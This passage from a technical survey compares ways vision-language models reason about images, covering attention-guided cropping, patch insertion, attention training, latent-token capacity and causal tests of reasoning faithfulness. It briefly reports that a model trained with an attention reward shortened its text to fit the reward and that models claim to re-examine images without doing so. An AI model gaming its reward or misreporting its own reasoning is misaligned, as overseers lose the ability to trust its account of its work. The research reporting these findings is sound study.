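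Veo 3 would have been a poor choice for the L-shape puzzle. Wiedemer and colleagues tested it on visual analogies, where it had to apply a change shown on one object to another. It could handle changes of colour and size, but on rotations and reflections it scored below the 33% expected from guessing. Xu and colleagues' trained video model did better on an example much like the L-shape puzzle. It rotated a block 180 degrees with coherent frames in between, while the models that drew a single image or mixed images with text got it wrong.

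## The case for reasoning by directing attention

Words, latent tokens and generated pictures all add something new to the model's input. Some researchers think this is often unnecessary, because in many wrong answers about images, the visual tokens already contain the relevant detail but the model attends to the wrong ones. The most useful intermediate step would then be choosing which visual tokens to attend to.

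Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Attention Learning*, blame the usual training method. After they taught Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write out its reasoning and then trained it with GRPO, its accuracy on V* fell from 70.7% to 68.6%. GRPO changes the probabilities of words, so it only indirectly affects which parts of the image the model attends to. Models also often write that they are checking the image again, and *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) uses its VisualSwap tests to examine whether they do. In these tests, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking's accuracy dropped from 88.8% to 34.1%. An explicit intervention by the user restored most of the lost accuracy, so the model could still use the picture but didn't do so on its own.

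Attention is a medium only in a narrow sense, because it selects content that is already in the input and creates none.

### Extracting an attention map

Researchers measure which parts of an image a model attends to by reading the attention weights from one text position to each visual token. Every head in every layer has its own weights, so they must choose which to use. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei et al., 2025) uses the weights from the position where the model is about to write its answer. It averages them over all the heads in a single layer near the middle of the model, such as layer 14 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM from 2023. Averaging over all layers worked about as well for LLaVA-1.5.

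In LLaVA-1.5, each visual token corresponds to one patch, so the attention weights form a map of the image. Some other VLMs first blend the patches into a fixed number of tokens, so for these models Zhang and colleagues multiply the answer's attention to each token by that token's attention to each patch.

Raw attention maps are misleading because some patches get a lot of attention whatever the question. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (Berger, Chechik and Dalal, 2026) measured this in four VLMs. Patches along the image border got 1.2 to 1.5 times their fair share of attention, and one corner patch got almost 8 times its share. People mostly mark regions near the centre as relevant.

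Zhang and colleagues correct for this by running the model a second time with a generic prompt $q'$, "Write a general description of the image." If $a_i(q)$ is the attention to patch $i$ for the real question $q$, the *relative attention* is

$$r_i=\frac{a_i(q)}{a_i(q')}$$

Suppose a corner patch gets 6% of the attention under both the question and the generic prompt, while a patch showing a street sign gets 2% under the question and 0.5% under the generic prompt. The corner gets more raw attention than the sign, but its relative attention is only 1, compared with 4 for the sign.

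Averaging attention over heads can also hide a few that matter much more than the rest. *Gaze Heads* (Gandikota and Bau, 2026) identifies a small set of heads that attend to whichever part of the image the model is describing. Steering these heads towards another region often made the model describe that region instead, while steering randomly chosen heads from similar layers had much less effect. This is good evidence that some attention weights influence the output, though researchers still dispute how much attention maps explain in general.

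### Right place, wrong answer

Zhang and colleagues used relative attention to find out why VLMs miss small details. They tested models on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, and knew which box in each image contained the answer. LLaVA-1.5 answered 51% of questions correctly when the box covered at least 5% of the image, but only 39% when it covered less than 0.5%. When they also gave the model an enlarged crop around the box, its accuracy on the questions with these small boxes rose to 70%.

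The model might have failed to find the small writing, or found it but been unable to read it. To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues added up the relative attention inside the correct box and divided it by the average for all boxes of the same size in the image. The ratio was well above 1 in most layers of the four open models they tested, and it was about equally high for right and wrong answers.

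These models mostly attended to the right part of the image and still couldn't recognize what was there, which counts against the view that visual mistakes come from attending to the wrong place. It also means that we can use a model's own attention to find where a closer view would help.

The cropping method, ViCrop, does this without training. It slides windows of several sizes over the map and finds the position where each window contains the most attention. It then picks the window whose total differs most from the totals at neighbouring positions, which avoids windows that are much too small or too large. ViCrop enlarges that part of the image and adds its visual tokens to the original ones. It uses attention only to choose the region, and the crop itself is a step of visual CoT.

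The table shows accuracy with crops based on relative attention (in %):

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5 | With crop | InstructBLIP | With crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 47.8 | 55.2 | 33.5 | 45.4 |
| V* | 42.4 | 62.3 | 35.6 | 42.4 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 16.0 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| GQA (mostly large objects) | 60.5 | 61.0 | 49.4 | 49.8 |

Most of LLaVA's gain on V* depended on computing the map separately for blocks of the full-size image. Zhang and colleagues added this step because V* images are so large that shrinking them to the model's input size can erase the object needed to answer the question. Without it, LLaVA scored 47.6%. On TextVQA, the model's own attention was a better guide than separate image-analysis tools, which raised LLaVA's score to 49.4% at most. ViCrop helped little with counting and with relations between objects because it picks only one region.

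### Inserting patches between lines of reasoning

ViCrop selects an image region once, before the model answers, but a longer solution may need a different part of the image at each step. *Interleaved-Modal Chain-of-Thought* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore inserts visual tokens into the written reasoning. Its method, ICoT, also needs no training. Whenever the model writes a line break, the system averages that position's attention over all layers and selects the image patches with the highest weights (16 for Qwen2-VL). It copies the vectors of these patches into the sequence in their original order, and the model then writes its next line.

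The copied vectors are placed after the reasoning so far and pass through the language model again, so the model can process them in light of that reasoning. Gao and colleagues also tried copying the stored keys and values instead, which saves computation. With this change, the older model Chameleon's accuracy fell from 32.3% to 31.5% on M³CoT, a set of multi-step questions from science, mathematics and common sense.

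The original gains were small. With one worked example in the prompt, Chameleon scored 28.4% on M³CoT when it answered directly, 30.6% with text CoT and 32.3% with ICoT. Qwen2-VL scored 45.4%, 42.5% and 46.0% under the same conditions, so ICoT mostly recovered the accuracy lost with text CoT. The "up to 14%" improvement in the paper's abstract is a relative gain, from 22.1 to 25.2, in how closely long answers matched the wording of reference answers.

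ICoT's choice of patches also tends to be out of date, because it depends on what the model has just written and the next step may concern something else. *Lookahead Prediction-Guided Adaptive Visual Refocusing for Interleaved Multimodal Reasoning* (Wang, Ji and Ye, 2026) compared the patches ICoT selected with those the next step needed. The median overlap (the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either) was only 0.16. Two sets of 16 patches that share four would score 0.14.

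Their solution, LPAVR, uses a feature that some newer models have for speed: a small extra module drafts several tokens ahead, and the main model confirms or rejects them. LPAVR first inserts the patches ICoT would choose, then has the model draft six tokens. It looks at where attention goes during the confirmed ones and selects a second set of patches from that. If the first set covers less than a quarter of the attention on the second, LPAVR discards the draft and continues with the second set. Accuracy on M³CoT (in %):

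| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 62.2 | 63.4 |
| Text CoT | 69.5 | 76.1 |
| ICoT | 72.7 | 77.3 |
| LPAVR | 74.1 | 81.6 |

ICoT helps these newer models too, and looking ahead adds a little more. Gemma gained 16 points from LPAVR on the maths questions but only about 2 and 3 on the other two categories. Qwen scored 72.7% when it always used the second set, the same as with ICoT, so the benefit on this benchmark came from choosing between the two sets.

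Other designs avoid inserting so many patches. *Beyond Static Visual Tokens* (2026) describes repeated insertion as redundant and unstable. Its system first groups the image into a small set of regions relevant to the question. At each step, a small network chooses one region or stops. *Thinking Once Is Enough* (2026) proposes routing the relevant visual detail within a single pass before resorting to extra visual input.

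### Copying a teacher's attention

A model with poor attention could also learn from a better one. In *LaViT*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to imitate the attention of the 32-billion-parameter version. They had found that a student trained only on the teacher's answers doesn't learn to attend as the teacher does. The student's and teacher's attention maps differed most on words for attributes and spatial relations, which depend most on the picture.

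They also report that the teacher put 18.8% of its attention inside the relevant box when it was right and 9.2% when it was wrong, and conclude that focused attention is necessary for correct reasoning. That conclusion is too strong, because a larger box will usually contain more of the attention, and larger objects are also easier to recognise. Zhang and colleagues compared boxes of equal size and found little difference between right and wrong answers, though they tested different models.

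LaViT produces four latent tokens before it answers. During training, two losses apply to the last of them. One makes it resemble the teacher's final-layer vectors for the image, which already reflect the question. The other compares the student's attention $p$ from that token with the teacher's map $A$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{traj}}=\sum_i A_i\log\frac{A_i}{p_i}$$

where $i$ runs over the patches. Wu and colleagues call the teacher's map a "trajectory", but it is an average over all layers, heads and words of the answer, cut down to the eight strongest patches. The student therefore learns which places mattered overall, not the order in which the teacher drew on them.

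The student could ignore its latent tokens and answer directly from the image. To prevent this, training begins by nearly blocking attention from the answer to the image, so that information about the picture can reach the answer almost only through the latent tokens. Training does this by adding $\ln\gamma$ to the answer's attention scores for the image patches before the softmax, which multiplies each patch's weight by $\gamma$ before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. The factor $\gamma$ rises from one millionth to 1 over the first 400 training steps and stays there for the remaining 600.

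Wu and colleagues trained on 14,567 examples. The fairest comparison is with a student that trained on the same examples using text alone (accuracy in %):

| Benchmark | Original 3B model | Text-only training | LaViT | LaViT without attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP | 62.3 | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| Relative depth | 61.3 | 70.2 | 78.2 | 75.0 |
| Relative reflectance | 29.9 | 34.3 | 45.5 | 44.0 |
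| Spatial relations | 81.1 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 78.3 |
| IQ test | 24.0 | 28.0 | 32.0 | 30.7 |

The attention loss accounts for 1 to 4 points on each. These differences are fragile, because scores changed by similar amounts between nearby points in training. Wu and colleagues used the 1,000-step version of LaViT because it did best on these same benchmarks. After 200 more steps, its score fell from 81.8% to 76.9% on spatial relations and from 32.0% to 28.7% on the IQ test. The larger gains on depth and reflectance are more convincing, but they come from the whole design, including the latent tokens.

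### Boxes written as text

An older approach has the model write down which part of the image to focus on. In *Visual CoT* (Shao, Qian and colleagues, 2024), the source of LVR's training data, the model writes the corner coordinates of a *bounding box* as its intermediate step. The system then returns a crop of that region.

A written box is easier to check than an attention map, because anyone can draw it on the image without choosing layers and heads. GRPO can also train the model to choose better boxes, as it did with DeepEyes. But a box is less precise. The smallest box around the L in the grid puzzle has six cells, two of them empty, while an attention map can pick out exactly the four filled ones, or several separate regions at once. Training a model to write boxes also takes many labelled examples.

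Newer datasets address some of these problems. *VisReason* (2025) argues that earlier datasets are too small and lack examples that examine an image in several rounds. Its solutions move from the whole image to particular regions. *VG-CoT* (2026) replaces human annotators with automatic object and text detectors, and links each reasoning step to coordinates in the image.

*GazeVLM* (2026) combines the two approaches. The model writes the coordinates of an area, and rather than cropping the image, the system suppresses attention to everything else while the model reasons about that area, then restores the full view. This method keeps the selection readable and adds no visual tokens, but it can't recover detail that the encoder lost.

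### Training attention directly

Li and colleagues apply reinforcement learning to the attention weights themselves. Their method, RAL, takes the last layer's attention, averaged over heads, from each generated token to everything before it. Alongside the usual GRPO objective, it minimises

$$A\cdot D(p_{\text{new}},\,p_{\text{old}})$$

where $A$ is the solution's GRPO score, $p_{\text{old}}$ the attention when the model produced that solution, and $p_{\text{new}}$ the attention after an update. The divergence $D$ is zero when the two are equal. With a positive score, training keeps attention close to the old pattern, and with a negative score it pushes attention away. RAL never specifies a correct region. It can preserve a good pattern that the model has already tried, but this term doesn't strengthen it further.

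RAL scored 73.3% on V*, compared with 68.6% for GRPO, and beat GRPO on all eight image benchmarks and six of seven video benchmarks. Its lead on V* grew from 1.6 to 6.3 points as the limit on visual tokens per image rose from 512 to 2,048, which fits the idea that directing attention well matters more when there are more visual tokens. However, RAL scored only 2.6 points higher on V* than the original model, a difference of five questions.

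Li and colleagues also trained a version that answers without any written reasoning. It scored 72.3% on V* and beat GRPO on five of the seven video benchmarks. They take this as evidence for attention training, but they did not compare it with a GRPO model that also answered directly. Since written reasoning seems to hurt performance on some of these tasks, leaving it out may explain part of the gain.

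Berger and colleagues reward a model for attending to the parts of an image that its reasoning describes. Their method, Self-Saliency, splits each solution into steps and keeps those that describe the image. A separate object-finding model marks the regions each step mentions. The reward is higher when the average attention in those regions is large relative to the attention on the most-attended patch in the image. The reward uses only two attention heads in layer 22 of 36, chosen because their scores best predicted correct answers.

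Over 25 benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 61.1% before training, 63.5% after the same training without the attention reward, and 64.3% with it. Rewarding attention to the centre of the image gave 63.4%, and rewarding attention to objects named in the question gave 63.3%, no better than leaving the reward out. The reward therefore helps only when the regions come from the model's own reasoning, and even then it adds only 0.8 points on average.

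The reward also didn't work quite as its name suggests, because the model mainly changed its text to fit its attention. Average solution length fell from 230 to 150 tokens, and the steps referred to larger regions, which are easier to attend to. Berger and colleagues gave the same text to the models from before and after this training. The two rewarded heads attended to the named regions no more after training than before, and attention across the whole layer rose only slightly.

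Other 2026 methods use attention in more specific ways. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) trains the attention of a special "focus" token directly on patches inside labelled boxes. It then masks part of the image to find which words depend on that part, and rewards correct solutions that attend to the image at those words. *VAttnPO* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) records where the model attends when given the correct answer. Without training attention directly, it credits each word in a solution according to how well the model's attention matches that pattern.

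### Looking at the L-shape

Directing attention better mostly improves perception. On VisuLogic, a set of visual logic puzzles, Self-Saliency scored 24.4%, compared with 24.8% without the attention reward and 26.6% for the original model. *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that an attention reward helped with perception in physics problems, possibly at the expense of symbolic reasoning. Work on individual attention heads also suggests that looking at the image is only part of the process. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) examines what determines the next thing a VLM describes. The top 100 heads in the published gaze-head ranking included 23 of the 32 heads that read the next item from the image, but only 4 of the 16 that relay information and none of the 16 language heads.

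The rotation puzzle shows the limit of this approach, since attending to a shape doesn't rotate it. Suppose again that one visual token covers one cell. A model that attends perfectly to the L selects the tokens for (1,1), (2,1), (3,1) and (3,2). If the system copies them back into the sequence, the model has the same L in the same orientation.

A series of looks can do more. Cell $(a,b)$ of the rotated grid has the same contents as cell $(4-b,\,a)$ of the original. Suppose the model looks at the original cells in that order and the system copies each one, with F for filled and E for empty:

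```
cells to look at         copied tokens

(3,1) (2,1) (1,1)        F F F
(3,2) (2,2) (1,2)        F E E
(3,3) (2,3) (1,3)        E E E
```

The copies now form the rotated grid. But the rotation comes entirely from the order in which the model looks at the cells, and the model has to compute that order in words or hidden states. ICoT would also lose the rotation, because it puts selected patches back in their original order. The approach works here only because every cell of the answer appears somewhere in the input. It couldn't show the hidden side of a stack of cubes, because that side isn't in the input image.

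Advocates can reply that a model can combine attention with other ways of reasoning. In ICoT, RAL and Self-Saliency, the model still reasons in words, and better attention gives it better visual information to reason from. LaViT uses attention to shape latent tokens. *Latent Visual Contrastive Reasoning with Multi-Branch Exploration* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines attention and latent tokens even more directly. Its model computes several weighted averages of the visual tokens, each with its own attention weights, and feeds them all in as latent tokens, so that several candidate regions stay available while it answers. Each average is still only a blend of the encoder's output, so any rotation would have to happen in the layers that process it.

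## How much one step can carry

On paper, the mediums differ enormously in how much a single step can hold. The capacity of a step, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different forms it can take. Most rows of this table use the dimensions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. It can't draw, so the picture row assumes a generator that builds each picture from 1,024 image tokens, with a fixed vocabulary, or *codebook*, of 8,192:

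| Step | Possible forms | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 151,646 | 17.2 |
| A box on a 32 by 32 grid of visual tokens | 528 × 528 | 18.1 |
| 16 visual tokens copied out of 1,024 | about 2¹¹⁶ | 116 |
| A generated picture | 8,192¹⁰²⁴ | 13,312 |
| One latent token of 3,584 numbers, 16 bits each | 2⁵⁷³⁴⁴ | 57,344 |

This count equates one latent token with 3,300 words or four pictures, which probably overstates how much a token holds in practice. A photograph of 896 by 896 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contains at most 19.3 million bits. Qwen2.5-VL turns it into 1,024 vectors with a combined capacity of 58.7 million bits. The encoder can't add information to the photograph, so at least two-thirds of that capacity is unused.

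Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, give a more careful formula for $m$ latent tokens:

$$C = m\,d_{\text{eff}}\log_2 B$$

Here $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of coordinates that can vary independently, and $B$ is the number of values the model can distinguish in each. A latent token needs only 18 of these coordinates, each with two distinguishable values, to hold more information than a word. So vectors can probably hold more information than words, but the formula doesn't measure how much of that capacity a model uses.

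Many problems also need little room. The state of the rotation puzzle is nine cells, each filled or empty, which takes 9 bits. If the solver knows that the shape is an L of four cells, possibly mirrored, there are only 16 ways to place it on the grid, so the state takes just 4 bits, which even a single word can carry.

### Why a step can't add information

Let $X$ be everything the model received, $Y$ the correct answer and $Z$ an intermediate step that the model computes from $X$. The *data processing inequality*, a basic theorem of information theory, states that

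$$I(Z;Y)\le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. Having $Z$ as well as $X$ doesn't help either, since $I(X,Z;Y)=I(X;Y)$. Anyone who has $X$ could have computed $Z$, so $Z$ can't reveal anything about the answer that $X$ left open. Random choices along the way don't change this, as long as they are independent of the answer.

The theorem applies to words, vectors, generated pictures and shifts of attention. It doesn't apply to steps that bring in new data, such as searching the web, or cropping the full-size photograph when the model received only a shrunken copy.

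Steps can still help, as pictures did with the bouncing ball, because extracting an answer takes computation. For example, the number 3,127 completely determines its smaller prime factor, but someone who can't factor the number can't find the answer. If another person writes "53 × 59", the first can answer at once, even though that line adds no information in the theorem's sense.

*Usable information* measures this by fixing a set $\mathcal V$ of possible readers, for example all the functions that the model's remaining layers could compute:

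$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to Y)=\min_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\left[-\log_2 f(Y)\right]-\min_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\left[-\log_2 f(Y\mid Z)\right]$$

The first term is the average surprise at the correct answer for the best reader in the set without the step, and the second is the same average with the step. If the best reader gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 without the step and 0.9 with it, the surprise falls from 1 bit to 0.15, so the step carries 0.85 usable bits. Unlike mutual information, this quantity can grow as a model processes its input.

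How much a step can carry also depends on the model reading it. Writing the rotated grid row by row, with 1 for a filled cell and 0 for an empty one, gives 111100000, which is 480 in binary. The three digits of 480 encode the whole state of the puzzle, but a model that has never learned this code would get more from a list of the four filled cells' coordinates.

### What fits into one vector

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) measured how much text a language model can recover from one input vector. The researchers froze the model, put a trainable vector in front of a text, and adjusted the vector by gradient descent until the model reproduced the text. With Llama-3.1-8B, they recovered up to 1,568 tokens from a single vector.

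The token count exaggerates what the vector holds, because a language model can predict much of an ordinary text by itself. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured how many bits of uncertainty about the text the vector removed, a form of usable information. For Llama-3.2-1B, the vector removed about 2,120 bits, or 6.5% of its nominal capacity of 32,768 bits. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it removed about 4,870 bits. Each Llama model scored about the same on old books, recent fan fiction and random words, so the limit seems to come from the model rather than the kind of text.

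A capacity of 2,000 bits is still more than a hundred times that of a word. But gradient descent found those vectors through many small corrections toward a finished text, whereas a reasoning model has to produce each vector in one pass. Existing encoders, which also compress text without a separate search for each vector, typically fit no more than about ten tokens into a vector without loss.

Even perfect recovery doesn't make the content useful. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment under stricter conditions. The original test gave the model the correct text so far and checked its next token. Llama-3.1-8B got 99.96% of tokens right that way, but only 40% when it had to continue from its own output. The errors tended to fall on the first tokens, and one early mistake disrupts everything after it. Tarasov and colleagues still fitted an average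 of 1,438 tokens into a vector by adding one token at a time and stopping when perfect recovery failed.

They then placed these vectors in front of benchmark questions, with the original text still in the prompt. The models became moderately less accurate on multiple-choice questions and failed almost completely when they had to write out answers. Blocking the vector's interactions in the early layers restored their ability to answer. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that such a vector steers the model into reciting a text but doesn't give it content it can use for anything else. They also cut models down to their first few layers and found that capacity rose with every increase in depth or width, so the amount a vector can carry depends on the network that processes it.

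Liu and colleagues' system, Coca-Cola, compresses the results of a web search into a few latent tokens for an AI agent. During training, the agent chooses its next action once from the full results and once from the latent tokens, and the compressor learns to make the two choices match rather than to reproduce the text. In every test, the agent answered questions more accurately with the latent tokens than with the full results, probably because the full results contained so much irrelevant material. However, these tokens replace the output of a tool, not the agent's own reasoning.

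For reasoning itself, the measurements are less encouraging. Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, audited six latent methods, three of them trained for latent reasoning and three that work on existing models without training. One of their measures gives the model the latent vectors $T$, asks for the answer, and compares its surprise at the correct output with two extremes:

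$$r_Y=\frac{\text{CE}(Y\mid\varnothing)-\text{CE}(Y\mid T)}{\text{CE}(Y\mid\varnothing)-\text{CE}(Y\mid Y)}$$

CE is cross-entropy, the average surprise. The ratio is 0 if the vectors are no better than nothing and 1 if they are as good as the output text. Every method averaged below one half. Seddik and Fard conclude that the methods shorten the chain but don't otherwise compress the reasoning. However, two of the trained methods did well on another measure, which puts the vectors back where the written steps would have been and checks how closely the model's next words match. Those vectors may hold more than $r_Y$ suggests, in a form that the model can use only where training put it.

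Adding vectors doesn't reliably help either. When Jiang and colleagues varied the number of latent tokens in UniVLR from 0 to 36, accuracy typically peaked at a moderate number and then fluctuated or fell. If the capacity of the vectors were the bottleneck, accuracy should have kept rising.

### A search held in one vector

Capacity should matter most when a model has to track many possibilities at once. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) makes the best theoretical case for vectors by studying such a problem. The input lists the one-way links of a network, a starting node and two candidate destinations, exactly one of which can be reached from the start. To search all routes in parallel, the model has to remember which nodes it has reached. With $n$ nodes, that set takes up to $n$ bits, while a word naming one node carries only $\log_2 n$ bits. For 1,000 nodes, that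 is up to 1,000 bits compared with about 10.

Their construction gives every node $v$ its own vector $u_v$ of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. If $\mathcal V_c$ is the set of nodes within $c$ links of the start, the latent token after $c$ steps is

$$t_c=\frac{1}{\sqrt{|\mathcal V_c|}}\sum_{v\in\mathcal V_c}u_v$$

This is what researchers mean by *superposition*: one vector that is the sum of several alternatives. A small network shows how the search proceeds:

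```
links:   A→B   A→C   B→D   C→E   E→F   G→H
start:   A          candidates: F or H

t0 =  A
t1 = (A + B + C) / √3
t2 = (A + B + C + D + E) / √5
t3 = (A + B + C + D + E + F) / √6
```

A two-layer transformer is enough. The first layer copies the two ends of each link into that link's position in the text. In the second layer, the current latent token acts as the query. Its dot product with the source of a link is positive if the model has already reached that source and zero if it hasn't. For $t_1$, the product is 0.58 for the links from A, B and C, and 0 for those from E and G. Attention therefore adds B, C, D and E to the vector. The small network after attention then removes faint traces of other nodes and makes the remaining weights equal, which gives $t_2$.

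To answer, the model compares $t_3$ with the two candidates. The product is 0.41 for F and 0 for H, so it picks F. The vector $t_3$ encodes which nodes are reachable but not the routes to them, so a model that had to name the route would also need the earlier vectors.

The number of steps is at most the network's diameter $D$, the most links that any shortest route needs. For text, the best known result is still the one for the street-map problem, that about $n^2$ tokens are enough. With 100 nodes and a diameter of 5, that means at most 5 vectors against about 10,000 tokens. Zhu and colleagues don't prove that text needs that many, and list such a proof as future work. In the small example, a model could write each new layer of the search as "B C", "D E" and "F", which takes five names against three vectors. A model that writes a single route, however, risks following A to B to D and getting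 stuck.

The proof also requires each vector to have at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has tokens, so that every token can have its own perpendicular direction. Qwen2.5-VL would need 151,646 numbers per vector but has 3,584. Directions that are only nearly perpendicular would fit, but the nodes would then interfere with each other slightly.

### Do trained models search this way?

Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model from scratch on a version of the logic benchmark ProsQA. It was almost always right when it reasoned with latent tokens, but it solved about 75% of the problems when it reasoned in text, no better than with no intermediate steps. A 12-layer model reasoning in text reached 83%. The training solutions contained only the correct route, so the text models had no examples of exploring several routes.

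Inside the two-layer latent model, the vectors pointed more towards reachable nodes than unreachable ones, as the theory predicts, but they didn't weight all reachable nodes equally. By the fourth step, links on the correct route received about eight times as much attention as the average reachable link, so the model had learned something closer to a prioritised search than a uniform one.

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found the same kind of search only in models trained from scratch. They also tested Soft Thinking, which needs no training and feeds back an average of the word vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities. In principle, this average can keep several alternatives open. But in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, the weights had an average entropy of only 0.18 nats, so nearly all the weight was on one word. Replacing the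 average with that word's vector hardly changed the hidden states.

Ordinary language-model training seems to cause this. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fed equal mixtures of random words to Pythia-1B, a small open model, and decoded the hidden states at each layer. In the last layers, the states decoded to only a few words, however many the mixture contained. The effect was absent in the same network with random weights and grew gradually during training. Fine-tuning GPT-2 with Coconut didn't remove it, and the fine-tuned model answered almost as well without its latent tokens.

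*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) takes the opposite view and proposes a way to train superposition into existing language models. It converts each latent step into probabilities over the vocabulary and compares the most probable words with the written words the step replaces. A match shows that the vector contains traces of those words, but not that later layers use them.

The models trained from scratch provide evidence that vector length matters. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues kept the models at about 15 million parameters and shortened the vectors as they added layers. Accuracy on ProsQA was 96% with 2 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, but 72% with 12 layers and vectors of 320. With vectors of 64 numbers or fewer, no model got above 68%, even with 12 layers.

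### Parallel steps and random steps

Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, extend the theory beyond networks of nodes. They describe a computation as a graph in which each node is an operation that depends on the results of others. The *size* of the graph is the number of nodes, and its *depth* is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations. A model reasoning in text can evaluate the graph in a number of steps proportional to its size, because each token records one result. Latent tokens and looped transformers need a number of steps proportional to its depth, because one vector can hold the results of many nodes. For example, adding 1,024 numbers in pairs has a depth of ten. However, the model has to grow with the size of the graph.

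They also prove a version in terms of circuits. The class TC$^k$ contains the problems that circuits with majority gates can solve at a depth of about $(\log n)^k$. With about $(\log n)^k$ latent steps, a model with large enough vectors can solve exactly the problems in TC$^k$, but with the same number of written tokens it can solve only problems in TC$^{k-1}$. Latent steps have a strict advantage if TC$^{k-1}$ is smaller than TC$^k$, which is a standard assumption but unproved. The advantage is in the number of steps, since text can also solve these problems given enough tokens.

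Xu and Sato tested this on four tasks (accuracy in %):

| Task | 8 loops | 8 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining a series of group operations | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Finding whether two nodes connect | 99.0 | 81.0 | 100.0 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 99.7 | 47.3 | 82.5 |
| Edits needed to turn one string into another | 90.7 | 76.5 | 94.8 |

Looped transformers got further than text reasoning in eight steps on all four tasks, but with 64 steps, text matched or beat them on three. The experiments used looped transformers because they were easier to train than Coconut, so the results are more direct evidence for recurrent depth than for latent tokens.

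Text has its own advantage, because a model that samples its words can make random choices. Some counting problems are too hard to solve exactly but easy to estimate by random trials. One example is to count the settings of a hundred switches that satisfy at least one of several conditions, such as "switch 1 on and switch 7 off". The model can write its random choices down, check them, and average over many trials. With high probability, its estimate will be within any chosen percentage of the true count after a reasonable number of steps. A latent token of the usual kind is a fixed function of what came before, so every trial using such tokens would give the same result. By a similar argument, a model using text can sample almost evenly from all valid colourings of a network. In the experiments, the looped model kept returning to a small subset of them.

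This separation assumes that some of these problems have an efficient randomised method but no efficient deterministic one. Many complexity theorists expect instead that every efficient randomised method has an efficient deterministic counterpart. If they are right, the formal separation disappears, although random trials may still be simpler and faster.

Latent tokens can also be random. In *Latent Thought Flow* (2026), Zou, Huang and colleagues train a model to predict a mean and a spread for each latent token, then sample the vector from that distribution. Uni-LaDiR also involves randomness, since it generates its latent blocks from noise. Xu and Sato's proof doesn't cover such systems.

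### What the steps cost

A 7-billion-parameter model does roughly 14 billion arithmetic operations for every position in its input, whatever that position contains. A latent token therefore costs about as much as a word. The waiting time depends more on how many passes have to happen one after another, because the model can read many positions at once but usually generates them singly. The language model's share of the work is roughly this:

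| Step | Positions | Passes in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| One word or latent token | 1 | 1 |
| 16 copied visual tokens | 16 | 1 |
| A crop enlarged to 896 by 896 pixels | 1,024 | 1 |
| A picture generated token by token | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The crop also needs the vision encoder, a tool call and a few words to specify the box. Methods that only train attention, such as RAL, add nothing at test time. Recurrent depth adds no positions but uses more compute for each one.

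Latent methods save tokens mainly by leaving out words, which make up most of what UniVLR's competing methods generate. *Latent Thought Flow* also penalises length directly by multiplying the reward for a good answer by $e^{-\lambda T}$, where $T$ is the number of latent tokens and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Its chains were 27% shorter on average than those of strong competing latent methods, and its accuracy was 9.5% higher.

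Cutting tokens saves proportionally less time. Liu and colleagues reduced their agents' token use by 70 to 89%, but the running time by only 24 to 56%. In one test, input fell by 88%, output by 58% and time by 33%. Most of the tokens saved were input, which a model processes quickly, and the compressor takes time to run. Summarising the search results in words cut the input by more than half but raised the time from 96 to 121 seconds, because another model had to write the summaries.

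Loops are also difficult to compare with words. When a model writes a word, it reuses stored keys and values, so it does little arithmetic and spends much of its time fetching data from memory. A looped transformer recomputes the whole sequence on each loop, which takes more arithmetic but keeps the processors busier. Xu and Sato argue that the delay per step is therefore similar, though they don't report timings.

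Generating pictures takes far more computation than generating words, as Singhi and colleagues found with their system, and video would take even more. For Qwen2.5-VL, just reading an uncompressed eight-second clip would take about as much arithmetic as writing 230,000 words, not counting the extra attention over such a long input.

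## Whether the answer depends on the intermediate steps

A latent token can carry far more information than a word, but that capacity is wasted if the model answers directly from the question and the original image. Better benchmark scores don't show whether the model uses its intermediate steps, because training it to produce them also changes the weights it uses to read the image. Researchers therefore alter the steps and check whether the answer changes.

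### Replacing the steps and keeping the input

Call the image and question $X$, the intermediate steps $Z$ and the answer $Y$. Information can reach the answer through the steps ($X\to Z\to Y$) or directly ($X\to Y$). Good steps and right answers will tend to occur together in both cases, since an easy question makes both more likely. To separate the two routes, an experimenter lets the model produce its steps, replaces them with something else, $z'$, and has it answer with the input unchanged. The comparison is between

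$$P(Y\mid X)\quad\text{and}\quad P(Y\mid X,\ \mathrm{do}(Z=z'))$$

where "do" means that the experimenter sets $Z$ instead of letting the model compute it.

In the grid puzzle, suppose the model has written that the rotated L fills (1,3), (1,2), (1,1) and (2,1), and must now give the column of the only filled cell in the second row. The experimenter changes (2,1) to (2,3) in the list. If the model answers "column 3", it took its answer from the list. If it answers "column 1", it may never have used the list, or it may have detected the error and recomputed the cell from the image.

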